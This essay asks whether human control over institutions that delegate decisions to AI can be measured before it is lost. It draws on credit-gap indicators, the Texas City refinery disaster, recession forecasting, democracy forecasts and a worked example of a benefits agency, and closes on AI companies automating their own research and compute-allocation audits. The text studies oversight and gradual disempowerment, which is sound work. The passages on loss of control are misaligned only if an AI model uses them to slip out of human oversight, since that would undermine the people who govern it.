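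Labor's share of US national income was falling long before today's AI. In a speech covered by EconoTimes' *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (2026), the Federal Reserve's Barr said the share stayed between 60% and 65% after the Second World War and began to fall in 2001. In Roytburg's *Workers' share of America's income is at a record low* (2026), the chief economist of the consultancy EY-Parthenon said the surprising productivity gains so far also predate AI.

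The definition of labor's share also matters, because a decline that is obvious in one series can look minor in another. *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026* (Bureau of Labor Statistics, 2026) uses a different measure from the one behind the 49.6% figure. *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (Phillips, 2026) shows a decline from 66.2% in late 1960 to 53.7% in early 2026 for businesses outside farming. Kulveit and colleagues used another source and described a share of around 60% as remarkably stable for over a century.

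The labour share still matters to Kulveit and colleagues' argument because it indicates how much the economy depends on people's work. If the share fell towards zero, workers would lose much of their bargaining power and most households would lose their main income. Kulveit and colleagues also want statisticians to measure AI's share of GDP separately from the shares of labour and capital.

### Public opinion and policy

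Political scientists can measure popular control more directly by comparing what the public wants with what the government does. In *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page examined 1,779 survey questions from 1981 to 2002 that asked Americans about proposed changes in federal policy, and recorded whether the government made each change within four years. They found that economic elites and organised business groups had substantial independent influence, while average citizens had little or none.

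The study's timing shows how slowly such evidence can arrive. The outcome of a question from 2002 could remain open until 2006, and the article appeared in 2014. By then the newest questions were 12 years old and the oldest 33. Much of this delay came from collecting and analysing the data, which researchers could now do faster. They would still have to wait to see whether the government acts on each proposal.

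Critics have disputed the result. Middle-income and rich Americans agreed on most proposals, which makes it hard to separate the two groups' influence. But if Gilens and Page were even partly right, average citizens had limited control over federal policy long before AI could have taken it away. This supports the criticism that the gradual disempowerment argument needs a better account of how well institutions serve people now.

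### A benefits agency over five years

An invented example shows how these measures might work together. A government agency decides 10,000 disability claims a month. Its 200 caseworkers each spend 150 hours a month on claims, an average of three hours per claim. In month 0, the agency signs a contract for an AI system that recommends a decision on every claim. The law still requires an official to make the final decision. At the same time, the agency publishes a plan to reduce its staff over five years.

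| Measure | Month 0 | Month 6 | Month 24 | Month 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides, according to the law | An official | An official | An official | An official |
| Caseworkers | 200 | 100 | 40 | 10 |
| Most time available per claim | 3 hours | 90 minutes | 36 minutes | 9 minutes |
| Recommendations that staff overrule | No data yet | 8% | 1% | 0.2% |
| Planted errors that staff catch | No data yet | 70% | 20% | 5% |
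| Claims staff could decide without the system | 100% | 50% | 20% | 5% |
| National labour share | No effect | No visible effect | No visible effect | No visible effect |
| Match between opinion and policy | No result | No result | No result | Outcomes for questions asked by month 12 |

In month 0, anyone can calculate from the staffing plan that officials will eventually have at most nine minutes for each claim, even though the law suggests that nothing will change. Nine minutes may be enough for simple claims, and the plan can't show how good the system will be. But a legislator who thinks nine minutes is too little can object before the agency loses any staff.

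By month 6, staff overrule 800 recommendations a month, which looks like active supervision. An audit finds that the system is wrong in 6% of cases, or 600 a month. If staff catch real errors as often as planted ones, they correct 420 of these and miss 180. The other 380 recommendations they overruled must have been right, or at least defensible. So the staff are still checking, but the overrule rate makes their checking look more accurate than it is.

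By month 24, the system's error rate has fallen to 4%, but staff miss most of its mistakes. It makes 400 mistakes a month and staff overrule it only 100 times, so at least 300 get through. These figures don't support the explanation managers could give, that staff overrule the system less because it has improved. Reviewers now catch one planted error in five. The agency also couldn't return quickly to its old methods, because 40 caseworkers could decide only 2,000 of the 10,000 claims.

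In month 60, a new minister wants the agency to treat people with fluctuating illnesses more generously. She has the legal power to order this, but the supplier needs 14 months to change and test the system. If she switches it off in the meantime, the remaining ten caseworkers can decide 500 claims a month, and 9,500 people a month will join a queue. The minister still has formal authority, but the agency's real authority now lies largely with the system and its supplier. She could recover that authority by hiring and training new staff, but this would probably take years.

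A second agency could also overrule just 0.2% of recommendations but have far more control, because it keeps enough trained staff to decide every claim by hand, catches most planted errors and practises switching the system off twice a year. Its staff rarely intervene because the system rarely needs correcting. Only the other measures distinguish this agency from the first.

The late measures add almost no information in either case. If each of the 190 lost jobs paid $80,000 a year, the first agency's payroll would fall by $15.2 million, about half a millionth of a $33 trillion economy. Thousands of similar agencies and companies would have to make the same change before it became visible in the national labour share.

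A study like Gilens and Page's would do little better. By month 60, researchers could know the four-year outcomes only for questions asked in the first 12 months. They would also compare public opinion with the laws the government passed, and a government could pass every popular law while the agency kept deciding claims as before. If they stopped asking questions in month 12 and took as long to publish as Gilens and Page did, their results would appear in month 156, 13 years after the agency signed its contract.

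## What have early indicators achieved in other fields?

Bank regulators, refinery managers, economists and political scientists have spent decades looking for signs that trouble is coming. Some of their indicators have given years of warning, but they have also produced many false alarms, and people have rarely trusted them enough to let them trigger action automatically.

### Credit booms and bank capital

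A bank fails when its losses exceed its capital, the shareholder funding that can absorb losses. Before many banking crises, lending grows much faster than the economy for several years. After the crisis of 2007–09, regulators therefore created the countercyclical capital buffer, extra capital that banks build up during a lending boom and can use when the boom ends. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's *Guidance for national authorities operating the countercyclical capital buffer* (2010) explains how to calculate a suggested size for the buffer.

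The calculation starts with all the money that households and non-financial companies have borrowed, as a percentage of GDP. It then subtracts the long-run trend:

gap = credit-to-GDP ratio − trend

The trend comes from the Hodrick–Prescott filter, a statistical method that draws a smooth line through a series of numbers. The filter chooses the line that minimises:

sum of (ratio − trend)² + λ × sum of (change in the trend's slope)²

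The first term keeps the line close to the data, and the second limits how much it bends. The committee makes the line very stiff by setting λ at 400,000, because credit cycles last about four times as long as ordinary business cycles. The calculation for each quarter uses only data up to that quarter.

If the gap is 2 percentage points or less, the suggested buffer is zero. At 10 points or more, it is 2.5% of risk-weighted assets, a total of the bank's loans and investments in which riskier ones count for more. In between, it rises in a straight line:

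buffer = 2.5% × (gap − 2) ÷ 8

At the end of 2005, British households and companies owed £1,654.6 billion and GDP was £1,254.1 billion, a ratio of 131.9%. The trend was 127.0%, so the gap was 4.9 points and the suggested buffer was about 0.9%. The committee's British figures show how the gap developed before and during the crisis, which it dates from the third quarter of 2007:

| Quarter | Credit-to-GDP ratio | Trend | Gap | Suggested buffer |
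|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2004, second | 122.7% | 121.8% | 0.9 | 0 |
| 2004, third | 125.4% | 122.6% | 2.8 | 0.25% |
| 2005, fourth | 131.9% | 127.0% | 4.9 | 0.9% |
| 2006, second | 139.1% | 129.4% | 9.7 | 2.4% |
| 2007, third | 150.3% | 136.3% | 14.0 | 2.5% |
| 2009, first | 171.3% | 147.5% | 23.8 | 2.5% |

The gap passed 2 points three years before the crisis. Preparation would have taken up much of that time, because banks get up to a year's notice of an increase in the buffer. The 2.4% buffer suggested by the mid-2006 figures might have taken effect only as the crisis began.

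The credit-to-GDP gap was widest in early 2009, when banks needed to use their buffers. Credit was still growing while GDP was shrinking, so the ratio of credit to GDP rose quickly. The gap can help supervisors decide when to build a buffer, but they need other evidence, such as banks' losses, to decide when to release it.

### How well the credit gap predicts crises

Claudio Borio and Philip Lowe, economists at the Bank for International Settlements, proposed this measure in 2002. In *Assessing the risk of banking crises* (2009), Borio and Mathias Drehmann tested indicators based on credit and asset prices against the crisis then under way. They found that the indicators had signalled trouble fairly successfully in several countries, including the United States.

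The Basel Committee also considered share prices, property prices, banks' profits and banks' losses, and judged that the credit gap had performed best. Property and share prices usually fell back towards their trends too long before a crisis. Low losses were a poor warning sign because banks lose little in any good year, not only during dangerous booms.

In the year before nine very severe crises, the gap averaged about 17 points. It was much less useful when a crisis came from abroad. Germany's gap averaged about −11 points in the year before its 2007 crisis, which the committee attributes to international exposures. The rules partly allow for this by basing each bank's buffer on the countries where it lends, so a German bank with many American loans would need extra capital during an American boom.

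In *Which Credit Gap Is Better at Predicting Financial Crises?*, Drehmann and Yetman (2021) measured the credit gap's errors in predicting crises, using data from 41 economies between 1970 and 2017. They looked for a threshold that would flag at least 66% of the quarters in the three years before a crisis. A gap of 6 points met this target, but it also flagged 29% of normal quarters.

Because crises are rare, most of these warnings would be false alarms. Suppose a country has one crisis every 25 years. If we exclude two years for the crisis itself, 12 quarters fall in the three years before it and 80 are normal. The gap would be above 6 points in about eight of the 12 and 23 of the 80, so only about a quarter of the warnings would come in the three years before a crisis. Drehmann and Yetman still think the gap is worth using, because a banking crisis typically costs at least a year's GDP.

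Better formulas have not solved the problem. The best alternative they tested would give one fewer wrong signal over ten years of quarterly readings.

### Revisions to the credit gap

A supervisor also has to calculate the trend without knowing what will happen next. *The unreliability of credit-to-GDP ratio gaps in real-time* (Edge and Meisenzahl, 2011) compared the American gap as it would have been calculated at the time with the gap calculated once later data were available. The revisions were about as large as the gap itself.

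Most of the revision came from re-estimating the trend, and very little from corrections to the credit and GDP figures. Suppose that in one quarter the credit-to-GDP ratio is 130% and the trend appears to be 120%, so the gap is 10 points and the suggested buffer is at its maximum. If credit keeps growing for several years, a new calculation may put the trend for that quarter at 127%. The gap for that quarter then falls to 3 points and the buffer to 0.3%, even though the original data were correct.

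Using the Basel formula, Edge and Meisenzahl found that the early and revised gaps had opposite signs in 27% of quarters. When the early gap was in the top tenth of its past values, the revised gap was also in the top tenth only 40% of the time. However, the early gap signalled a boom in 91% of the quarters when the revised gap was in the top tenth.

They also estimated how much two false alarms could have reduced lending. A buffer of 2 percentage points introduced at the end of 2001, as the United States was coming out of a recession, could have reduced lending by $45 billion to $141 billion. The same buffer in mid-2003 could have reduced it by $53 billion to $162 billion.

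Whether these alarms were false is debatable. Edge and Meisenzahl call an alarm false if the revised gap is lower, whereas Drehmann and Yetman judge it by whether a crisis follows. The 2003 alarm came about four years before the American crisis, and the gap remained high until then. If a supervisor had acted in 2003 and kept the buffer in place, banks would have been better protected in 2007 but would have lent less for several years.

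Results also differ by country. Giese found that the criticism did not seem important for Britain, where the credit-to-GDP gap had given advance warning of past crises. Quast found that the gap worked well for the United States but gave implausibly long warnings elsewhere, including one in Belgium that lasted from the mid-1990s to 2005. In *The credit-to-GDP gap and countercyclical capital buffers*, Drehmann and Kostas Tsatsaronis accepted many of the critics' points but defended the gap as a robust single indicator across a large group of countries.

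### Why many countries now keep a buffer in normal times

The Basel rules require supervisors to calculate and publish the gap, but supervisors can set a different buffer from the one it implies if they explain why.

Many bank regulators have since stopped waiting for a warning sign before requiring a capital buffer. By November 2024, at least 17 jurisdictions had adopted, or were adopting, a buffer above zero for times when risks are neither high nor low, according to the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's *Range of practices in implementing a positive neutral countercyclical capital buffer* (2024). The normal rate ranges from 0.5% in Greece to 2% in countries such as Britain and Sweden. One reason for the change is that supervisors may recognise a growing risk too late or underestimate it. Hong Kong changed its law in 2023 so that it can require a buffer without evidence of excessive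 credit growth.

A permanent buffer also helps with shocks unrelated to credit. The Bank of England released its buffer after the 2016 referendum on leaving the European Union and again during the Covid-19 pandemic. It could not have anticipated either event from lending data. Arbatli-Saxegaard and Muneer (2020) surveyed 33 countries and found that the pandemic was the first downturn in which countries used the buffer widely. By March 2026, 25 countries in the European Economic Area had a buffer above zero or had announced one, according to the *Annual Report 2025* of the ESRB, the EU body that monitors risks to the financial system.

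Even a timely warning might have led to too little protection. The Bank of England's analysis suggests that British banks would have needed a buffer of 3.5% to 5% in 2007 to absorb their losses without severely restricting lending, but the formula's maximum was 2.5%.

Banking shows that people can prepare for a hidden danger without being able to predict it. An institution that relies on AI could similarly keep some trained staff at all times, instead of waiting for evidence that it needs them.

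### The explosion at Texas City

On 23 March 2005, workers restarting a unit at BP's refinery in Texas City overfilled a tower with flammable liquid. The liquid escaped and its vapour exploded, killing 15 people and injuring 180, according to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board.

At the board's urging, BP set up an independent panel, led by former US secretary of state James Baker, which examined all five of the company's American refineries. The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007), usually known as the Baker panel, concluded that BP had "mistakenly interpreted improving personal injury rates" (quoted by Izundu in the *Oil & Gas Journal*) as a sign that its refineries were safe from major accidents.

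Injury rates mostly reflect common accidents such as falls and cuts. Preventing fires, explosions and toxic leaks, which engineers call process safety, depends on safeguards such as working alarms and well-maintained equipment. A refinery can lower its injury rate by improving its stairs and handrails while its alarms get worse.

Hopkins (2009), in *Thinking about process safety*, argues that injury rates misled BP because they measured the wrong kind of safety, and rejects the common conclusion that BP should have relied less on lagging indicators and more on leading ones. The panel itself recommended that BP count fires, explosions and hazardous releases, which are also lagging indicators because they are known only after something has gone wrong.

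Hopkins also found that the panel used the terms "leading" and "lagging" in several different ways. This can easily happen. Suppose a refinery skips an inspection, a valve later sticks, a small leak follows, and then the plant explodes. The leak comes after the poor maintenance and before the explosion, so it is a lagging indicator of the maintenance and a leading indicator of the explosion.

Specialists still disagree about which measures to call leading indicators. The industry's Center for Chemical Process Safety developed common measures partly in response to the inquiries into Texas City, and its *Process Safety Metrics* says they can serve as a leading indicator of potential problems. *Why a near miss is never a leading indicator* argues that a near miss is already an unwanted outcome, because some safeguard has failed. It also argues that companies undervalue lagging indicators. A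 refinery could accept either view and still investigate the leak in April.

Small incidents are useful because they happen often enough to count. Suppose a refinery normally has 20 small leaks a year and one major explosion every 30 years. If conditions deteriorate and both become twice as common, managers will probably notice the increase in leaks within a year, but they could wait decades for enough explosions to detect the change.

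But staff can make these numbers look better without making the refinery safer. The Baker panel recommended linking pay to safety indicators, which gives managers a reason to improve safety but also to leave leaks unreported. An auditor could compare reported leaks with maintenance records, or check whether reports fall sharply just before bonuses are due.

The lesson from Texas City is that a measure's connection to the feared harm matters more than how early it is available. A benefits agency could repeat BP's mistake by treating prompt payments and polite staff as evidence that people still control its decisions.

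### The recession that did not arrive

The Conference Board, an American business research group, publishes its Leading Economic Index every month. The index combines ten series that have tended to change direction before the wider economy:

- weekly hours in manufacturing and new claims for unemployment benefits
- manufacturers' orders for consumer goods, their orders for equipment, and a survey of new orders
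- permits to build homes
- share prices, an index of credit conditions, and the difference between long-term and short-term interest rates
- consumers' expectations of business conditions.

The Conference Board calculates each series' monthly change and gives less weight to series that normally move a lot. If share prices typically change by 3% in a month and factory hours by 0.5%, a 3% fall in share prices affects the index about as much as a 0.5% fall in hours. A rise in new unemployment claims lowers the index, because it suggests the economy is weakening.

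The Conference Board publishes each month's index about three weeks after the month ends. It estimates the data that are not yet available and revises the index later. Official confirmation of a recession takes much longer. The committee that dates American recessions did not announce until December 2008 that one had begun in December 2007.

The index started falling before the recessions that began in 2001 and 2007. It started falling again in early 2022, and in July the Conference Board said a recession was likely around the end of that year. The index kept falling through 2023, but the economy grew by almost 3% that year and by a similar amount in 2024. In February 2024, the Conference Board said the index no longer signalled a recession, although it was still falling.

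One likely reason is that the index gives heavy weight to manufacturing and interest rates. Factories were struggling and the Federal Reserve was raising rates quickly, but consumers kept spending on services and employers kept hiring. The index is also based on few cases, since the United States had only nine recessions between 1960 and 2020. A combination of series that worked in most of them may fail if the next downturn or boom has a different cause.

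Even the recent past was unclear. Official figures first showed GDP shrinking in the first two quarters of 2022, which many people treat as the definition of a recession. A later revision turned the second fall into a small rise.

If a law had required the government to cut taxes as soon as the Conference Board predicted a recession, the cuts would have started in the summer of 2022, when inflation was about 9%, and would probably have made inflation worse. The response should match the reliability of the warning. A company, by contrast, could sensibly have delayed a new factory or kept more cash in 2022, since it could easily reverse either decision.

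### Forecasting the decline of democracy

Recessions have an official definition and a committee that dates them, but researchers trying to predict democratic decline disagree about whether it has already happened.

Much of the evidence comes from Varieties of Democracy, or V-Dem, a research project at the University of Gothenburg in Sweden. It asks thousands of experts to rate countries on questions such as how much the government censors the media. Several experts usually answer each question, and a statistical model adjusts for differences in how strictly they rate. The project also sorts countries into four classes, from closed autocracies to liberal democracies. Researchers have used its data to estimate each country's risk of dropping to a lower class within two years.

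These forecasts have the same problem as the credit gap, because such drops are rare. An earlier model of political instability gives an idea of what accuracy is possible. In 2010, Jack Goldstone and colleagues reported that the model could distinguish countries heading for civil war or a collapse of democracy from stable ones two years in advance, with over 80% accuracy.

Suppose a forecast of democratic decline did equally well, catching 80% of the countries that were about to drop a class and wrongly flagging 20% of the others. If six of 170 countries drop within two years, the forecast gives these results:

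| | Countries that drop a class | Countries that don't | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 5 | 33 | 38 |
| Not flagged | 1 | 131 | 132 |

Only about one warning in eight would be right. The forecast would still be useful, because a flagged country would be more than ten times as likely to decline as an unflagged one. An organisation could use it to decide where to send election observers, but a warning would be a poor reason to impose sanctions.

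These calculations assume that researchers can recognise a decline when it happens. In 2024, the political scientists Andrew Little and Anne Meng questioned whether the evidence showed a worldwide decline in democracy. They examined measures that require relatively little judgement, such as how often governments lose elections, and found little sign of a decline over the previous decade, although expert ratings had fallen. Little and Meng suggested that experts might have become more pessimistic, perhaps because the media were paying more attention to threats to democracy. They did not rule out a decline that only experts could detect, but thought the existing evidence did not justify claiming one.

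Their critics, including Carl Henrik Knutsen and other researchers connected with V-Dem, replied that countable facts leave out much of what makes a country democratic. A government might take over the main television stations and put allies in charge of the courts, then win an election with an accurate count of the votes. Researchers also need judgement to decide which facts to count and how to classify them.

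The dispute matters for early warning because expert ratings and election results may change at different times. If experts notice pressure on judges and journalists before it affects elections, their ratings should fall first, and stable election results would be no reason to dismiss their concern. But if experts are reacting to the general mood, their ratings could fall in countries where nothing has changed. Researchers could test this by checking whether countries with falling ratings later have fewer changes of government than similar countries with stable ratings, though the test would take several elections.

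Governments can also adapt to what observers count. A leader who wants to avoid criticism for jailing journalists can ruin their newspapers with tax fines instead. Expert raters are better at catching this, but their ratings are harder for an outsider to check.

The lesson from this dispute is to agree, before the change begins, on a starting point and on what would count as decline. Otherwise, people may still be arguing about the measure when they need to act. V-Dem's researchers can ask experts to rate past years, but nobody can go back and test how well an agency's staff decided cases before it started using AI.

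### Comparing the indicators

The four fields have different weaknesses:

| Indicator | Warning time | False alarms | Later revision | Room for manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit gap | Often two to three years or more | 29% of normal quarters at a threshold of 6 points | As large as the gap itself in the United States | Small; the gap counts loans from all lenders |
| Small leaks and fires | From days to years | Most do not lead to a disaster | Small, apart from late reports | Large; staff can leave incidents unreported |
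| Leading Economic Index | Usually several months | A prolonged one from 2022 | Regular, as missing data arrive | Small; it combines many sources |
| Forecasts of democratic decline | One to two years | About seven in eight warnings in the example above | Possible whenever experts reconsider past years | Moderate; governments can switch to less visible methods |

A longer warning isn't always better. The credit gap can be high for years before a crisis, and political support for a precaution may disappear in the meantime. A leak gives engineers less time but shows them where to look, so they can often repair the fault within days.

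The indicators hardest to manipulate are mostly those that cover a whole economy. One bank can do little to change a country's credit gap, whereas a refinery manager can easily change the number of leaks reported. Measures of human control over a single agency would be closer to the refinery's figures, because the agency's own managers would collect most of them.

Indicators in the four fields do not normally trigger major decisions without someone's approval. Banking comes closest to an automatic trigger. Supervisors use judgement to decide whether a boom is dangerous and to set the buffer. Once the buffer is in force, a bank that falls short automatically faces limits on payments to its shareholders. Those limits depend only on the bank's capital, which supervisors can measure much more reliably than they can judge the danger of a boom.

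Compute thresholds skip the first of these steps. A company whose model exceeds the EU's threshold must notify the Commission, even if nobody has judged the model to be dangerous. That fits Heim and Koessler's advice to attach only light duties to a crude measure. The same approach could work for an agency replacing staff with AI. If reviewers start missing more planted errors, a rule could automatically require an outside inspection, and the inspectors could decide whether the agency should stop cutting staff.

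## Must measures of human control lag behind its loss?

Regulators can use training compute early because a developer plans each large run in advance, and the plan contains a number. Human control of an institution may offer nothing comparable. The argument that measures of control must always come late has four premises:

1. No single planned event in an institution corresponds to a training run, so an early rule would have nothing to attach to.
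2. Control is a disposition, an ability that shows only when people try to use it.
3. People lose control through many small choices, none of which looks like a loss.
4. By the time the loss shows, people are less able to respond.

If all four are true, people will find out that they have lost control only when the knowledge is of little use.

### What "late" means

The argument leaves open how early control must be measured. The benefits agency in the earlier example started relying on its AI system in month 0. By month 24, its staff could decide only a fifth of the claims without the system. At some later date, the agency might become unable to rebuild its staff. A test in month 24 would come two years after the agency started relying on the system, but it could still come years before rebuilding became impossible.

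A simple model shows how much time might remain. Suppose each experienced caseworker can train two new ones a year, who can then train others. The staff can triple every year, so the time needed to get back to 200 caseworkers is:

years = ln(200 ÷ current staff) ÷ ln 3

| Experienced caseworkers left | Time needed to rebuild |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.6 years |
| 40 | 1.5 years |
| 10 | 2.7 years |
| 1 | 4.8 years |
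| 0 | No answer; the agency must find trainers elsewhere |

In this model, the agency can still recover even if the warning comes in month 60, when ten caseworkers remain. A much earlier warning is also possible. If legislators want the agency to be able to recover within two years, it needs at least 23 experienced caseworkers. With steady cuts between month 24 and month 60, it falls below that number in about month 45, which anyone can work out from the staffing plan in month 0.

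Real agencies would do worse than the model if their former staff had found other jobs or if the supplier held all the records. But a measure can detect a loss of control after the decision to delegate and still before the point of no return, so the argument needs more than evidence that control is hard to see at the start.

### Handovers with a date

Many delegations are planned events. A ministry signs a contract, a legislature passes a statute that lets software decide, or a board approves a budget with fewer staff. Canada and the European Union have rules that apply at such moments, before an institution starts using a system.

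Canada's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, which took effect in 2019, covers federal systems that make administrative decisions about people or help officials make them. Before putting such a system into production, a department must complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment and publish the results. The assessment is a questionnaire about the project's purpose, its data, the type of decision and the planned safeguards. The answers produce a percentage score, which places the system in one of four levels, each covering about 25 points. Systems at levels I and II may decide without direct human involvement, but a person must make the final decision at levels III and IV.

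A department can deduct 15% from a system's score if its safeguards earn at least 80% of the available points. For a system that scores 58%, the deduction brings the score below 50% and moves the system from level III to level II. The department can therefore remove the requirement for a human decision by promising safeguards on paper.

The levels depend on how serious the effects on the public would be and how easily they could be reversed, not on whether the department could go back to its old methods. The directive has called for backup plans at the higher levels in case a system becomes unavailable, but a plan isn't evidence that trained staff will still be there to carry it out.

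Article 27 of the EU's AI Act requires some users of high-risk systems to assess the effects on people's fundamental rights before first use. The requirement covers public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and companies that use AI to judge creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. The assessment must describe how and how often the organisation will use the system, whom it could harm, how people will oversee it, and what the organisation will do if something goes wrong. The organisation must then notify a national authority of the results. Under Article 49, public authorities must also register their use of most high-risk systems in an EU database, with a summary of the assessment. Entries for policing, migration and border control go into a section that the public can't see.

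The act, as adopted in 2024, set 2 August 2026 as the starting date for both duties. In November 2025, the Commission proposed postponing the rules for uses such as benefits decisions until 2 December 2027 at the latest.

In month 0, the forms required under both sets of rules would show the public that the benefits agency's system recommends a decision on 10,000 claims a month, that an official makes the final decision, and that staff can overrule the system. This information is useful, but it all concerns formal authority, the legal right to decide. Neither form has to include the most telling fact about real authority, which is that by month 60 officials will have at most nine minutes for each claim.

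The rules could also miss later changes. A Canadian department must update its assessment when the system's functions or scope change, but laying off reviewers changes neither. Under the EU act, the agency itself judges when its description of human oversight is out of date and should be updated. Another article requires the people who oversee a system to have the necessary competence, training and authority, but ten excellent caseworkers would satisfy it even if they were checking the work that 200 people used to do.

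Institutions can therefore have planned events comparable to a training run, but two differences remain. Some delegations have no date, as when caseworkers start pasting files into a chatbot without telling anyone, or a supplier adds recommendations to software that the agency already uses. Delegations also lack a common unit. Regulators can compare any two training runs in FLOP, but a count of decisions would rank 10,000 parking fines above ten decisions about military targets. A rule can list the kinds of decision that matter, as the EU act does, but lawmakers then have to keep the list up to date.

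### Testing control before anyone needs it

People can have control without using it, just as a glass can be fragile without ever being dropped. They need not wait for a crisis to find out whether they have it. Engineers learn how much weight a beam can carry by loading samples until they break, and an institution can test its own abilities in milder ways.

Bank regulators can test whether banks would withstand a severe recession without waiting for one. In 2009, the Federal Reserve estimated how much the 19 largest American banking groups would lose in a deeper recession, and found that ten of them needed about $75 billion more capital in total. Such tests rely on calculations about assets and loans, though, and people's skills are harder to calculate.

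Aviation researchers have measured skills directly. For *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner, Geven and colleagues put 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator and varied how much automation they could use. The pilots' ability to scan the instruments and handle the controls was mostly intact, even when they rarely practised it. They had more trouble with mental tasks that are normally automated, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display or recognising that an instrument had failed. An institution that tested only its staff's routine skills, such as filling in forms, might miss a similar decline in their judgement.

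The benefits agency could run two kinds of drill. In the simpler one, it switches the system off for a week. If it did this in month 24, about 2,300 claims would arrive that week and the 40 caseworkers could decide about 460 of them. Managers would then know how quickly the queue would grow in a real interruption.

The other drill tests whether people can change what the system does. A minister orders a small, harmless change to the rules, such as accepting a new medical form, and officials record how long the supplier takes to make it. In the example, the minister discovers in month 60 that her policy will take 14 months to put into effect. A drill in month 12 might have revealed a similar delay, while the agency still had about 80 caseworkers and could have negotiated a better contract.

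A drill can show that people lack control, but if it succeeds, it shows only that they have control when nobody opposes them. Staff who know the date can prepare, and everyone involved usually wants the exercise to succeed. A supplier that cooperates with a harmless change may resist one that would end its contract. Managers whose positions depend on the system may resist too.

No one can run a drill on a whole economy, either. A government could ask one agency to work without AI for a week, but it couldn't ask every company to do so to find out whether the country would cope. So the claim that control can be seen only when it is used is mostly wrong about single institutions, but closer to the truth about the economies and cultures that Kulveit and colleagues worry about.

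### Small losses and tipping points

People often give up control in small steps. If each of 20 changes removes 5% of the control that remains, people end up with 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, of what they had, although no single step looks alarming. Small steps make it hard to say which decision should have been stopped, but they don't make the total loss impossible to measure. Many things that change slowly are easy to measure, provided somebody records the starting point and keeps using the same method.

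A gradual loss of human control would be more dangerous if it led to a sudden one. Some lakes absorb fertiliser for years and stay clear, then quickly turn murky and remain so even when less fertiliser runs into them. *Early-warning signals for critical transitions* (Scheffer, Bascompte and colleagues, 2009) reviewed evidence that systems as different as ecosystems, the climate and the brain may give similar warnings before such tipping points. As a system approaches one, it recovers more slowly from small disturbances.

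A simple version of the idea is:

next deviation = a × current deviation + a new random disturbance

The number a is the share of a disturbance that remains after one period. Suppose an outage leaves the benefits agency with 1,000 extra claims. If a is 0.5 and the period is a week, 125 of them remain after three weeks. If a is 0.9, 729 remain. Slow recovery also makes the numbers fluctuate more, because new disturbances arrive before the old ones have faded:

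variance = (variance of the disturbances) ÷ (1 − a²)

As a rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the variance of the backlog roughly quadruples. Researchers can look for both signs in ordinary records without knowing exactly what causes the system to tip.

An agency could behave this way. As it loses spare staff time, each backlog takes longer to clear, and once claims arrive faster than the staff and the system can handle them, the backlog never clears. Slower recovery would then be a leading indicator of breakdown.

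But this signal is hard to detect. Suppose a rises from 0.5 to 0.7, and an analyst compares two years of monthly figures with the next two years. The uncertainty in the estimated change would be about 0.23, larger than the change itself. By the time the analyst had enough data, the agency might have passed the tipping point.

Early warning signals can also be false. In *Early warning signals and the prosecutor's fallacy*, Boettiger and Hastings (2012) simulated populations living in unchanging conditions and selected those that happened to collapse by chance. The records of these collapses tended to show the supposed warning signs, although none of the populations had been approaching a tipping point. Researchers who look back only at famous collapses will therefore find the signs too often. Their error resembles the prosecutor's fallacy of treating the small chance that an innocent person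 would match the evidence as the chance that a person who matches it is innocent.

Some losses of control will have no tipping point to detect. An agency that steadily cuts its staff under a published plan can lose its last experienced person without first becoming unstable. Scheffer and colleagues also recognised that a large outside shock can push a system into a new state without warning. Planned drills apply their idea better than watching for natural disturbances does, because managers know the size and date of a drill and can compare recovery times from year to year.

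### Limits on AI research

The worry that people will notice a loss of control too late is most pressing in AI companies, which are handing over their own research to AI. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says the company is delegating a growing share of AI development to AI systems. Its engineers ship on average eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. If they spend the same total time reviewing code, each line gets an eighth as much review time as before. According to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), the company warns in the filing for its sale of shares that it "may lose visibility across certain processes" and that people may then find those processes difficult to understand and control.

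Anthropic expects this trend could lead to recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs and develops its own successor. In November 2026, the Governor of California published recommendations that would let the state cap the development and use of such systems and would require transparency about automated AI research. Lawmakers have not adopted them.

A cap needs a quantity to limit. In June, the Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a commentary on a proposed framework for governing frontier AI, said that metrics for recursive self-improvement and loss of control do not yet exist. The governor's office describes self-improvement as a model designing its successor "without human input". A legal test based on those words would be triggered very late, and a company could avoid it by having one person approve every design.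 That person might have the right to refuse a design but no time to understand it.

Limits on how companies use their compute would be easier to define. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) suggest that AI companies disclose, perhaps every two weeks, how they divided their compute among kinds of work. A company would log each job with the chips and hours it used and the person or account responsible. AI classifiers and staff would sort the jobs, and an outside auditor would check the results. In their example, a company that isn't trying to slow down spends 66% of its compute on making its models more capable. One that has slowed down spends 20% on this and uses 51% to serve customers.

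*How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) proposes setting minimum shares by law, for example 70% for serving customers and 25% for safety research, which would leave 5% for everything else. Companies would have to publish nearly all the code and results of the safety research. Auditors then wouldn't need to decide whether a project was really about safety, because a company would be reluctant to publish work that could help its competitors.

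A company decides how to divide its compute before it runs the jobs, so regulators could ask for the plan as well as the record. But a company could cheat by mislabelling research or running it on somebody else's chips. Dean and Larsen consider their basic method too weak to verify a slowdown on its own, and estimate that extra measures could limit the error to about 6%. One of their checks is to publish descriptions of perhaps 30 projects the company has classified as not improving its models, chosen at random in proportion to their compute. If 10% of the compute in this category were mislabelled, the sample would have a 96% chance of including at least one mislabelled project. If only 2% were, the chance would be about 45%. Somebody would still have to recognise from the description that the project was mislabelled.

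These shares limit how fast a company improves its models, but they don't show who controls the work. A company could spend 20% of its compute on research and let AI agents run all of it, or spend 66% and have people approve every experiment. The logs could be more informative than the published shares because they would record which person or AI agent started each research job, so an auditor could calculate how much of the research people had started.

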